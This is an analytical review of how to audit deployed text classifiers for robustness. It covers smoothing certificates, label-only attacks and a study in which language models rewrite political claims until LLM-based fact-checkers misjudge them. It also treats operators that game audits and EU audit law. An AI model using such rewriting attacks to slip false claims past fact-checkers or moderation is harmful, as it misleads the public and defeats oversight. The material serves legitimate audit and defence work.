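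Random deletion can also protect against replacements. If it removes all r words that an attacker replaced, the attack has no effect. When each word is deleted with probability p, this happens with probability pʳ, so the correct label's share can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. At p = 0.9, a share of 92% stays above half after any five replacements. But deleting 90% of a 20-word review leaves about two words to classify. Huang and colleagues therefore make the deletion rate depend on the text's length, since longer texts usually remain recognisable after more deletions.

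Their certificates cover any insertions, deletions or replacements up to a fixed number, including edits that change the meaning. For example, adding "not" to "The drug is safe for children" is a single insertion. If the correct label depends on that word, a certificate that the label won't change guarantees an error. SAFER avoids most such cases by allowing only listed synonyms, so the value of its guarantee depends on the quality of the list.

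A smoothing certificate applies to the vote over a text's random variants, while a deployed service usually classifies each text once. Suppose an attacker finds a version of the film review that the service labels positive. If the service labels 80% of that version's random variants negative, the smoothed classifier is still correct and the certificate holds. But a customer who submits the altered review gets the wrong label. SAFER's main proposition, as printed, refers to the original classifier f, but the proof establishes the result only for the smoothed one.

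In the SAFER experiments, TextFooler cut an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 91% to 20.1%. The certified 87.4% applies only to the smoothed classifier, so quoting it for the ordinary one would have been badly wrong. For the certificate to apply, the operator would have to deploy the smoothed classifier, which means running the original classifier on many random versions of every incoming text.

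## Testing a live service

In most of the experiments so far, researchers attacked a model they ran themselves, so they knew which version they were testing and got the labels directly from the model. A live service adds steps before and after the model, and its operator can change any of them during a test. A label flip therefore shows only that the service treated two submissions differently. The tester has to rule out other causes before attributing the flip to the altered wording.

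### Between the text and the label

Services often change a text before classifying it, for example by correcting its spelling, translating it or cutting it off after a certain length. If a service keeps only the first 300 words of a review, replacing later words with synonyms can't change the label, so a failed attack there isn't evidence that the classifier is robust. Preprocessing can also cause a flip, for example when a spelling corrector replaces a rare synonym with a different word. As a control, the tester can submit copies of the original that differ only in spacing, punctuation or capital letters. If these also flip the label, the synonym probably isn't the cause.

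Preprocessing can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, one attack changed GPT-4o's label for 40.8% of a set of emotional tweets, but only 21.4% when a language model paraphrased each text before classification. If a service includes this paraphrasing step, a tester who attacks the model without it would overestimate the service's weakness.

Many services pass a text through several models in turn. A moderation service might check each comment against a list of banned words, run a small classifier on it, and send only doubtful cases to a large language model. If the service returns a wrong label, an auditor with label-only access cannot tell which step failed. The developer needs to know this to repair the fault, and only the operator's internal logs can show it. Without the logs, the auditor can draw conclusions about the service as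 a whole but not about any model inside it.

Operators also choose how high a score must be before the service acts. Suppose a service removes comments with an abuse score of at least 0.80. An altered comment whose score falls from 0.81 to 0.79 stays up, although the two scores are almost the same. To recognise such borderline cases, the tester can make a few versions of the comment with random harmless substitutions. If most of them also change the label, the attack's search contributed little. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.90 during the test, an unaltered comment with a score of 0.85 changes its label too. The tester can detect this by resubmitting the original alongside each altered version.

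Some services send doubtful texts to a person for review. A classifier might remove a comment within a second and a moderator restore it an hour later, so the label depends on when the tester looks. The tester should record the first and final labels, with the time of each, and ask the operator which decisions people made. A long delay suggests human review but doesn't prove it. A moderator who sees 30 versions of the same insult may also recognise the pattern, and later decisions would then depend on earlier ones.

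### Varying answers and silent updates

A fine-tuned BERT classifier normally gives the same text the same label every time, but a live service may not. A language model's output can be partly random, a fact-checker that searches the web may find different pages an hour later, and an operator may be testing two versions on different users.

Confirmation runs, which resubmit both versions, can be inconclusive. Suppose a service removes the original comment in 17 of 20 repeats and the altered one in 12 of 20. If both were equally likely to be removed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 8% of the time. Chance would not plausibly explain a result of 20 and 2. The 20 repeats should exclude the submission that first produced the flip, because the search selected that text for its changed label.

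The order of the repeats matters too. If the tester submits all the originals on Monday and all the altered texts on Thursday, an update on Wednesday can look like a successful attack. Alternating between original and altered texts spreads the effect of any change in the service over both.

Operators don't always announce updates. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. A tester can check for such changes by submitting the same unaltered texts at the start and end of each day and comparing the labels. If an update changes the label of 2% of texts, a random set of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one changed label, and a set of 150 has a 95% chance. Small changes in the model are more likely to change the labels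 of borderline texts, so using these makes the check more sensitive.

The submission log should also record the time of each submission and any version name the service returns. An operator can change the preprocessing or the threshold without renaming the model, so the same version name does not guarantee the same behaviour. If the labels of the fixed texts change, the tester should analyse the results from before and after the change separately.

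Early tests of commercial services show why the date of a test matters. In 2019, Li, Ji and colleagues presented TextBugger, which alters characters and words to attack what its title calls "real-world applications". Saxena attacked Google's language service a year later. Their results describe the services as they were then. If an auditor can't reproduce them now, the operator may have repaired the weakness, replaced the model or only moved a threshold.

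### Rewriting claims for fact-checking systems

The most detailed label-only test of such multi-step systems is *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, by Bethany, Choo and colleagues. It tests four systems that look for evidence about a political claim and then judge whether the claim is true or false:

- Verifact, a research system that combines Google search with GPT-4o-mini
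- ICL, a research system that combines Google search with the language model Qwen2-VL-72B
- Perplexity, a commercial service that searches the web as it answers
- ClaimBuster, an older service that looks for evidence by matching words

The 500 claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Bethany and colleagues reduced the site's six ratings to two, counting "half true" and everything above it as true.

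The attack rewrites whole sentences instead of replacing single words. One language model rewrites the claim, and a second revises the first model's instructions based on the outcome. The attack makes up to ten attempts per claim. An attempt succeeds if the system gives the wrong answer and the rewrite passes four automatic checks: two similarity scores, a GPT-4o judgement that the core assertion is unchanged, and a GPT-4o-mini judgement that the text is coherent.

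The table compares the full attack with a version that never revises its instructions and with the most successful of four word- and character-level attacks. The last column is calculated from the accuracy before the attack and the full attack's success rate.

| System | Accuracy before | Success, best word- or character-level attack | Success, rewriting without revised instructions | Success, full attack | Accuracy after full attack |
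|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% | 49% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% | 69% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% | 2% |

The calculation assumes that each success rate is a share of the claims the system first judged correctly. The paper gives a sample size of 500 for its margins of error, but one of its success rates against Perplexity is 0.23%, which matches 1 of the 431 claims Perplexity first judged correctly and cannot be a share of 500. The true margins are therefore slightly wider than the paper's, for example 4.7 percentage points instead of 4.3 for Verifact.

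ICL and Verifact are about equally accurate after the attack. The attack has a lower success rate against ICL, but ICL also made more mistakes on the original claims. About 85% of the claims in the full dataset are false, so a program that always answered "false" would be more accurate on the original claims than three of the four systems and nearly as accurate as Perplexity. No rewrite of a false claim could make that program wrong, because its answer never changes. The paper's success rates combine false claims that passed as true with true claims that a system rejected, and a fact-checker may consider the first kind of error much more serious.

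### How well the rewriting results hold up

The large gap between rewriting and word replacement is less informative than it looks. The four word- and character-level attacks need confidence scores, which the fact-checking systems do not provide. Bethany and colleagues therefore ran them on a surrogate, a RoBERTa model trained on similar claims, and then tested the resulting texts on the real systems. The attacks also had a limit of ten queries. If that limit applied on the surrogate, TextFooler would have run out of queries before it finished ranking the words in an average claim, which has about 17 words.

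The paper acknowledges that the comparison is "structurally asymmetric", but notes that the attack still did far better than word replacement when it never revised its instructions, so revising them is not essential. However, this version also submitted its rewrites to the real systems, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from rewriting and how much from direct access. A label-only word-level attack, such as HLBB, could have queried the same systems, but the paper tests none of the several such attacks it cites.

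ClaimBuster's 97.02% has a different weakness, because the study counts "not enough information" answers as errors. According to the paper, ClaimBuster often gives this answer when somebody rewords a claim, because its word matching no longer finds the evidence. The service has then failed to check the claim, but it has not endorsed a falsehood. An auditor should count these answers separately from wrong ones. Bethany and colleagues treat the ClaimBuster result as a reference point from an outdated design and base their main conclusions on the other three systems.

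The rewrites also may not have kept their correct labels. Three people rated 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, with moderate to good agreement on whether the meaning had changed (kappa = 0.61). The researchers used these ratings to set the similarity thresholds, but the pairs did not come from successful attacks, so the thresholds may fail on the texts that the attack selects. The GPT-4o check is also problematic because the same model wrote the rewrites.

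The successful rewrites often contained hedging words such as "might", "some" and "reportedly", which can change whether a claim is true. In an invented example, if a law closed no hospitals but a newspaper wrote that it had closed 40, the claim "The new law closed 40 hospitals" is false, while "The new law reportedly closed 40 hospitals" is arguably true. A system that changes its answer after such a rewrite may therefore be right. The study's labels make this more likely to matter because they count "mostly false" as false and "half true" as true, so a small softening could change the correct answer.

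Bethany and colleagues reply that two similarity measures from other model families support the GPT-4o check, that the successful rewrites scored well above the BERTScore threshold, and that the changes are stylistic. The scores are weak support because adding one word barely lowers them and the attack discards every text below the threshold. They list human evaluation of the successful rewrites as important future work. Until someone does this, the success rates measure how often a rewrite flipped the label and passed automatic checks, and the share of real errors is unknown.

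Random variation could also account for some of the flips. The results come from a single run, and the paper notes that its margins of error do not cover the randomness of the language models. If a system gave a wrong answer to 2% of repeated submissions of any claim it had first judged correctly, 18% of the claims would get at least one wrong answer over ten submissions. That is close to the full attack's success rate against Perplexity. The real variation may be much smaller or limited to a few claims. Submitting each original claim ten times would have measured it.

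Bethany and colleagues also suggest that higher original accuracy makes a system more robust, but their results are mixed, because Verifact was more accurate than ICL but easier to fool. With only four systems, which differ in their search methods, language models and designs, the study can't isolate the effect of any one feature. The Verifact results also come from a modified version, since the researchers replaced its original language model with GPT-4o-mini to save money.

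They also tested a defence that uses a language model to simplify each text before the fact-checking system receives it. This lowered the attack's success rate from 40.34% to 20.77% on Verifact, from 30.35% to 10.57% on ICL and from 19.95% to 10.43% on Perplexity. The experiment seems to have applied the simplifier to rewrites that the attack had already found, so it does not show how well the defence would work against a new search. The results also omit the effect of simplification on accuracy for unaltered claims. The simplifier's instructions include removing ambiguous qualifiers. If adding "reportedly" had made a false claim true, deleting it would restore the original claim, and the system's return to "false" would not correct an error.

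### Undocumented and changing labels

A tester can only call a changed label an error if the meaning of the labels is clear. Some classifiers return nothing more than "0" or "1". *Label Forensics* describes a way to work out what such labels mean:

1. A language model writes sentences around words from WordNet, and the investigator submits them to see which label each one gets.
2. A second model produces variations of these sentences. The method favours sentences whose variations keep the same label, and whose meaning is typical of that label and unlike the others.
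3. A language model proposes short descriptions of what the selected sentences for each label have in common.
4. An entailment model checks how many of the sentences fit each description.

The paper tests the method on five classifiers with known tasks. When the method generated new sentences for a label, the classifier gave them that label 92.24% of the time on average. This figure measures how often the method can produce texts that receive a given label, not how accurately it describes what the label means. For the emotion classifier the descriptions were good, such as "anger, hatred" for anger. The spam classifier gave the expected label to 96% of the generated sentences, but the method described its label for legitimate messages as "brightness, cleanliness". It described the label for jailbreak prompts as "fulfillment, prerequisites". An investigator who didn't already know the tasks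 could hardly have guessed them from these descriptions.

The paper also examines an undocumented two-label classifier from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Sentences with label 0 tended to be critical and those with label 1 approving, so the paper concludes that the model classifies sentiment. This is plausible, but the evidence is modest. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, label 0 had a similarity of 0.36 to "very negative" in a known sentiment classifier and 0.31 to legitimate messages in a spam filter. A tester could use such a result to choose texts for a first trial, but would still need the operator's definition before calling a label wrong, especially for borderline texts.

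Even documented labels can change from one answer to the next. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* considers services that return several labels at once, and language models that answer with a label outside the list they were given. For several labels, the paper measures the share of the original labels that disappear:

success = 1 − (1/n) Σ |Y_i ∩ Y′_i| / |Y_i|

Here n is the number of texts, Y_i is the set of labels for original text i, and Y′_i is the set for its altered version. The following examples are invented.

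| Labels for the original | Labels for the altered text | Share of original labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| joy, surprise, love | joy | 67% |
| joy, surprise, love | anger | 100% |
| joy | joy, anger, fear | 0% |

The average is 56%. The measure ignores added labels, as in the third example. If a moderation service adds "harassment" to a harmless comment that it also still labels "sport", the score is zero, even though the service may now remove the comment. An auditor should therefore report added and removed labels separately.

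For language models, the paper counts any change of label as a success. It gives the example of a model that answers "happy" when the list of labels contains "joy" but not "happy". If the model labels the original text "joy" and the altered text "happy", only the wording of the label has changed. The tester should decide before the test which answers count as the same label and how to treat answers that fit none.

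The paper's own attack uses 50 texts that the service has labelled to train a substitute model on broader groups of labels, then submits finished candidates to the service. It changed GPT-4.1's label for 50.3% of the emotional tweets with one candidate per text, and for 75.2% with five candidates, of which only one had to succeed. The paper describes the first result as needing a single query per text, but this doesn't count the 50 texts used to train the substitute. Some of the increase with five candidates could be random variation.

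The language models named in these two attack studies date from 2025 or earlier, so an auditor would need to run a new test on a service that uses a 2026 model.

### When the service recognises the test

A label-only search sends a service many nearly identical texts, which ordinary users rarely do. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues describe image-classifier defences that store past queries and flag new ones that resemble them. A text service could do something similar and then block the account, slow it down or repeat an earlier answer. If it repeats the original text's label for every variation, the attack fails even when the classifier would have misclassified one.

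A detection system that flags submissions is a legitimate protection and makes the service harder to attack in practice, but a test run with it on measures the classifier and the detection system together. To test the classifier alone, an auditor can ask the operator to switch off detection, and should report that result separately. If detection stays on, the auditor can use the operator's record of flagged submissions to identify which failed searches it may have affected.

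An operator may also deliberately treat the auditor differently. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw a cleaner sample than ordinary users did.

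Research on this problem mostly concerns fairness audits, which compare how often a system gives a favourable decision to different groups. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study a platform that serves its users with one model and answers the auditor with another. The auditor checks whether the second model is fair and whether it belongs to H, the set of models the auditor considers plausible for the task. They show that a platform that knows H can always pass by answering with a fair model from H. If the auditor bases H on a public dataset, the platform can work out H and prepare suitable answers. They therefore recommend that auditors collect their own labelled data and keep it private.

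Passing a fairness audit can take very few false answers. If an audit uses 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, and the platform exceeds the permitted gap by one percentage point, Godinot and colleagues show that changing two answers is enough. The auditor can include test texts whose true labels it already knows from another source. With k such texts, the probability of catching the manipulation is

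1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where m is the number of changed answers, n is the number of queries, and q is the probability that the platform does not recognise a test text. With m = 2, n = 400 and q = 0.8, five test texts catch the manipulation only 2% of the time, and 50 catch it 18% of the time.

Their remedy is to hide the audit texts in a larger set. The platform first labels the whole set and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves the labels for a random sample, using a cryptographic method that keeps the platform from learning which labels were taken. The platform would have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. This often roughly doubled the probability of detection in the paper's calculations. On a dataset of hateful posts, that probability remained very small even with 50 test texts, because one of the groups made up only 8% of the posts.

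Only part of a robustness test can use this method, because the hidden audit needs all the texts in advance and a label-only search chooses each new text based on the previous label. The method could protect a replay of old adversarial examples or an estimate based on random substitutions, since the tester can prepare those texts beforehand.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a dishonest developer who returns the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. In a robustness test, an operator could give every altered comment the label of the original, which would make all the attacks fail without changing the service's accuracy on ordinary texts. A failed search for attacks through the auditor's account is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, because an operator has little reason to fake errors. To check whether the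 service treats the auditor differently, the auditor can compare its answers with decisions that ordinary users received on the same texts and agreed to share.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes that a platform must give the same answer to a repeated query. A service built on a language model can break this rule by chance, so a mismatch does not prove dishonesty. The auditor first needs to know how much the answers vary for ordinary users, and then whether the answers to the auditor differ by more than that.

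*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) notes that an auditor cannot tell from queries alone whether a developer edited a model's parameters by hand. A developer can also train many models and present the one that looks best in an audit, and even access to the code and training data may not expose this. The paper suggests that developers register in advance their plan for choosing a model, so that an auditor with access to the code and data can check whether they followed it.

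Hiring several auditors does not solve the problem if one of them works with the platform. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses this case by comparing each auditor's new reports with that auditor's earlier ones, so an honest auditor with an unusual set of texts does not look suspicious merely for disagreeing with the others.

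## What audit rules ask and what access auditors have

Many of the problems in testing a live service arise because the tester sees only its labels. An auditor who can also read the operator's internal logs can check which model produced a label, whether the operator updated the service during the test, and whether a moderator made the decision. Some auditors have a legal right to this information, while others must rely on what the service returns.

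### Who may inspect what

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37 (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*), the operator must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions and avoid hampering their work.

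The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules and extends auditors' access to computer systems, testing environments and staff. Before the audit starts, the operator must supply the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, with current and past measurements, and explain how its algorithms interact.

The law requires these audits, but the platforms choose the auditors and, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, pay for the work. A platform may not influence the auditor's tests or conclusions, but it can hire a different firm the following year. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, wrote a relatively critical report, with negative opinions on matters that the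 Commission was already investigating. BDO (2025) carried out X's next audit. This alone doesn't show why X changed auditors, but an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to avoid tests that are likely to find failures.

The delegated regulation is also meant to keep auditing separate from other services. The European Commission considers that one-off tests of a moderation system for the platform's internal purposes can compromise an auditor's independence. A firm that runs a robustness test for a platform may therefore be unable to audit that platform soon afterwards.

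Outside the DSA, an operator can hire an auditor voluntarily, and the contract determines what the auditor sees. Business customers usually get the labels and often the scores, along with the product's documentation. Outside researchers may have only the labels any user sees. However, Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. Access to this data doesn't necessarily let them run tests on the model.

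| Tester | Basis for access | What the tester may inspect |
|---|---|---|
| DSA auditor | Law | Data, computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises |
| Auditor hired voluntarily | Contract | Whatever the operator agrees to |
| Business customer | Service agreement | Labels, often scores, product documentation |
| Vetted researcher | Approval by a regulator | Labels, and internal data for an approved project |
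| Other researcher or user | Public interface | Often only labels |

A DSA auditor can still choose a label-only test, for example to see how the service treats an ordinary user. But the auditor can check the result against internal records, and should explain any decision not to.

### Sufficient, relevant and reliable evidence

Most DSA auditors work under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for checking claims about matters other than past financial results. KPMG counted 17 first-year DSA reports that used the standard. The first-year reports on X and Wikimedia did not, but BDO's later audit of X did.

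A related standard, ISA 500, covers evidence in audits of financial statements and has a similar aim. According to the Irish version, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500*, the auditor must obtain enough suitable evidence to draw reasonable conclusions. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed a revision that would put more weight on judging whether information is relevant and reliable. The consultation runs until 15 December 2026, so the existing standard still applies.

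ISAE 3000 defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability.

To have sufficient evidence, an auditor needs more of it when the risk of a false claim is higher, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. An attack log can look like more evidence than it is. Attacking 90 comments with 1,000 submissions each produces up to 90,000 log entries, but an estimate of the attack's success rate rests on a sample of 90. One confirmed adversarial example is still enough to disprove an absolute claim.

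The log must be relevant to the requirement under audit. If a platform claims that its moderation works equally well in every EU language, an attack on English comments tests very little of that claim. If the requirement concerns harassment and the attack has turned a comment into harmless nonsense, the change in label is irrelevant, even though the log records it as a success.

**Reliability.** The IAASB offers four rules of thumb, which apply to attack logs as follows.

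| Evidence is more reliable when | Applied to an attack log |
|---|---|
| It comes from outside the audited company | An independent tester's log is better than a success rate in the operator's own report |
| The auditor obtains it directly | A label that the auditor's program received is better than an engineer's assurance that the model handles synonyms |
| It exists as a record, especially one made at the time | A log with times is better than a list of successes that somebody compiled from memory |
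| Good controls protect the company's internal records | The operator's decision log is worth more if the engineers who run the classifier cannot edit it |

These rules have exceptions. The auditor's own log is excellent evidence of what the service returned to the auditor's account, but weaker evidence of what other users receive if the operator could recognise that account.

Two independent records are better evidence than one. If the auditor's log lists a comment as "allowed" and the operator's log lists it as "removed", the standard requires the auditor to work out which further checks would resolve the conflict. A moderator may have changed the decision between the two entries, or the operator's log may be incomplete.

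The auditor must also consider evidence on both sides, and so must weigh failed searches and flips that human readers rejected along with the successes. An operator's written assurance that it did not update the classifier during the test is useful, but it is not sufficient evidence on its own under the standard. Version records or repeated submissions of unchanged texts could support it.

The IAASB notes that gaining assurance about a whole period is harder than gaining it about one moment. A DSA audit covers about a year, while an attack may take three days. The auditor can repeat the attack several times during the year or use the operator's version history to find out how long the tested classifier was in service.

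### What the auditor may conclude

ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion directly, for instance that the operator has complied. Limited assurance requires less work, and the auditor reports only whether anything has come up that suggests a material error. A failed label-only attack fits limited assurance better, because it shows that one search found nothing. DSA audits require reasonable assurance, so an auditor could hardly base a favourable conclusion about robustness on a failed attack alone.

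If the auditor cannot get enough evidence, the standard requires a conclusion with a stated exception, a refusal to give any conclusion, or withdrawal from the audit. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) left out the assessment of obligations for which there was too little evidence to give any level of assurance. Missing access limits an audit in this way only if no other procedure can provide the missing evidence. An auditor can still confirm a wrong label without scores, but may be unable to conclude anything about the previous six months without version records.

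An auditor who lacks the skills to run an attack can use an outside expert, such as a specialist firm that measures the attack's success rate. Under ISAE 3000, before using that rate as audit evidence, the auditor must check the expert's competence and objectivity and understand the field well enough to judge the work. The auditor must also take full responsibility for the conclusion.

### What EU law requires

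The EU rules cover different classifiers, and none of the provisions below requires a label-only attack.

| Provision | Text classifiers it covers | Treatment of adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 15 | Automated moderation by online intermediaries, with exemptions for small firms | Does not mention them; requires accuracy indicators and a possible error rate |
| DSA, Article 37 | Those that very large platforms and search engines use to meet their DSA duties | Does not mention them; requires an independent audit |
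| Delegated Regulation 2024/436 | The same as Article 37 | Gives them as an example of a suitable test |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Those in high-risk AI systems, such as software that filters job applications | Requires protection against adversarial examples where appropriate, but no particular test |

**Reported error rates.** Article 15 of the DSA requires yearly reports on content moderation. When a service moderates automatically, it must describe the system's purpose, indicators of its accuracy, its possible error rate and any safeguards. Very large platforms must report more often and give the accuracy indicators separately for each official EU language.

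An auditor cannot use an attack success rate to show that a reported error rate is wrong. Suppose a platform reports that its moderation classifier mislabels 3% of comments, and an auditor finds adversarial examples for 67% of a sample. Both figures can be correct, because the auditor searched for failures. To check the 3%, the auditor would draw a random sample of real decisions and have people relabel the comments.

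The delegated regulation requires auditors to assess whether the information a platform has to publish contains material errors or omissions. The European Commission also suggests tests that independently reproduce a system's accuracy figures. If the platform advertised its 3% figure as the error rate under deliberate evasion, the attack would also be relevant.

**Risks and countermeasures.** Adversarial tests fit better with Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. Platforms must consider deliberate manipulation of the service in their assessment. Auditors must judge whether the countermeasures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. If a platform relies on a classifier to stop threats, and threats regularly get through when one word is changed, that is evidence against the classifier's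 effectiveness. The auditor must also consider user reports and human moderators, which may catch many of the comments that the classifier misses.

DSA auditors must always test the operator's internal controls, its own measures for complying with the law. They must also test a service's compliance directly, including its algorithms, when they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. Adversarial testing appears only in the regulation's recitals, which explain the rules but create no duties of their own. The Commission lists it there as one possible test of deployed systems.

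Outside researchers can therefore influence an audit even if they see only labels. If they publish several adversarial examples that anyone can reproduce, an auditor could reasonably doubt the platform's claims about its classifier. The auditor would then have to run tests, with far better access than the researchers had.

The audit report must describe the methods the auditor designed before starting, the criteria for compliance, the size of error that would matter (the "materiality threshold") and any later changes. For a robustness test, this would cover the query budget, the allowed alterations and the share of confirmed errors that the auditor would treat as a failure. Samples must be representative, and the operator may not interfere with how the auditor chooses them.

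The criteria start from the operator's own benchmarks. If those benchmarks measure accuracy only on ordinary comments, a platform could meet them even though an attack succeeds easily. Under the regulation, the auditor's conclusion is "positive with comments" when a platform complies with its benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them. The auditor can use the remarks to recommend testing against altered texts, but the conclusion still counts as compliance.

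Overall audit opinions reveal little about any one classifier, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. In the second round of DSA audits, 19 platforms received negative opinions, but Compact (2026) reports that only 6% of results for individual obligations were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. To learn about automated moderation, readers have to look up the conclusion on that obligation and the tests behind it. The rules require auditors to attach their test documentation and results to the report.

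Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and classifying emergency calls, but not content moderation, spam filtering or sorting customer reviews, so most of the classifiers in published attack experiments would fall outside Article 15.

The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than the research literature. It applies the term to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A test with random synonyms is therefore closer to what the Act means by robustness, while a deliberate search for a label flip provides evidence about cybersecurity. The Act requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", so people can disagree about how much protection a given system needs.

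These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Until the duties apply, an auditor can use Article 15 as a voluntary benchmark but should not report a failure to meet it as a breach of the law.

The Act also does not require an outside auditor for every high-risk system. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance. However, the provider must give customers instructions for use that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which it has tested the system. A label-only test could help a customer check those levels.

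Article 55 explicitly requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing to identify systemic risks. But a moderation service built on such a model has its own instructions, thresholds and filters, so the provider's tests do not show how easily swapping in synonyms would make that service misclassify text.

### Technical standards

International standards offer limited help with label-only text attacks. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a 2021 overview, sorts methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks into statistical, formal and empirical ones. A tester can use some statistical methods without access to the model's internals, such as measuring accuracy on many altered inputs.

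ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal methods, which prove mathematically how a neural network behaves over a whole range of inputs. These proofs normally require the network's structure and weights, and they suit inputs that change gradually, such as pixels or sensor readings, better than words. To apply them to text, a tester would first have to define which replacements belong in the range, which again raises the problem of deciding whether two texts mean the same thing.

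CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been working on a standard for accuracy and robustness to support the AI Act. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, but only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so following a draft does not create this presumption.

### The argument that black-box access is not enough

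In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should see much more than a system's outputs. They classify access to labels alone as black-box, but access to scores as "grey-box", because the probabilities behind an output are internal information. They also consider white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about a model's development and use, such as code, training data and earlier test results.

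Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A rigorous audit should assess a system's worst behaviour, explain its decisions and help its developer correct faults.
2. Auditors with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and their choice of inputs shapes the result.
3. White-box access lets them run stronger and more efficient attacks.
4. Internal information also helps them explain a failure, while documentation and data help them trace its origin.
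5. Developers can provide this access without serious risk of leaks.
6. Audits that need more scrutiny should therefore have more access.

The earlier comparison of attacks with exhaustive checks supports the point about untested inputs. Casper and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee how a black-box system will behave. A tester can avoid part of this problem by limiting the claim to a set of texts small enough to check in full.

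The claim about stronger attacks holds more clearly for images than for text. White-box attacks usually rely on gradients, which Casper and colleagues acknowledge are harder to use on words. They also list evolutionary algorithms and local search among the black-box methods that can compete with white-box attacks, particularly against language models. Some of the best white-box attacks on language models produce strings that people cannot read. These strings can reveal real faults, but they would fail a test that requires the altered text to keep its meaning.

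More access cannot leave an auditor worse off, and gradients can help choose among synonyms. Casper and colleagues recommend combining white-box and black-box attacks, for example by using one attack's result as the starting point for another.

Their argument about causes is particularly convincing, because a developer cannot tell from labels alone which part of a service to repair, and retraining on the failed texts may not remove the underlying fault.

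It is less certain what internal information can prove. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If no program could determine from the chatbot's internal state whether the user was conservative or liberal, this would be better evidence of even-handedness than a collection of sample answers. But one program's failure doesn't show that a better one would fail too. The paper acknowledges that these methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem.

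Casper and colleagues propose three ways to prevent leaks: interfaces through which auditors can run white-box tests without copying the model, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. Secure rooms seem feasible now, at some cost. According to the paper, building an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure is an open research problem, partly because some harmless-looking outputs could let an auditor reconstruct the model.

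Casper and colleagues also warn that weak audits can do harm by creating unjustified trust. A failed label-only attack can do this if the operator presents it as proof of robustness. It does little harm in a report that states the auditor's access, the attack budget and what the result cannot establish. Casper and colleagues also call for openness about access and methods.

### The case for testing from outside

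*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit.

The case for auditing through queries alone is that an auditor can test an AI system repeatedly with little effort, use the same method whatever is inside the system, and create less risk than an auditor who holds the weights. The results also describe the system being audited, while a document may describe an older version or an intended one.

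Testing the whole service matters a great deal for text classifiers, because that is what people use. Preprocessing and filters can prevent some of the model's errors or cause new ones, so an attack on the model alone may overstate or understate the service's robustness.

Outside testing also needs less cooperation. A researcher can test a public service without waiting for the operator to provide a secure room, and other people can repeat the test. But the operator can still block an account, restrict the number of calls or forbid automated testing in its terms of use.

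*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far in describing black-box results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. The guarantee fails if the operator handles the auditor's queries differently from other users' queries, or updates the service after the audit.

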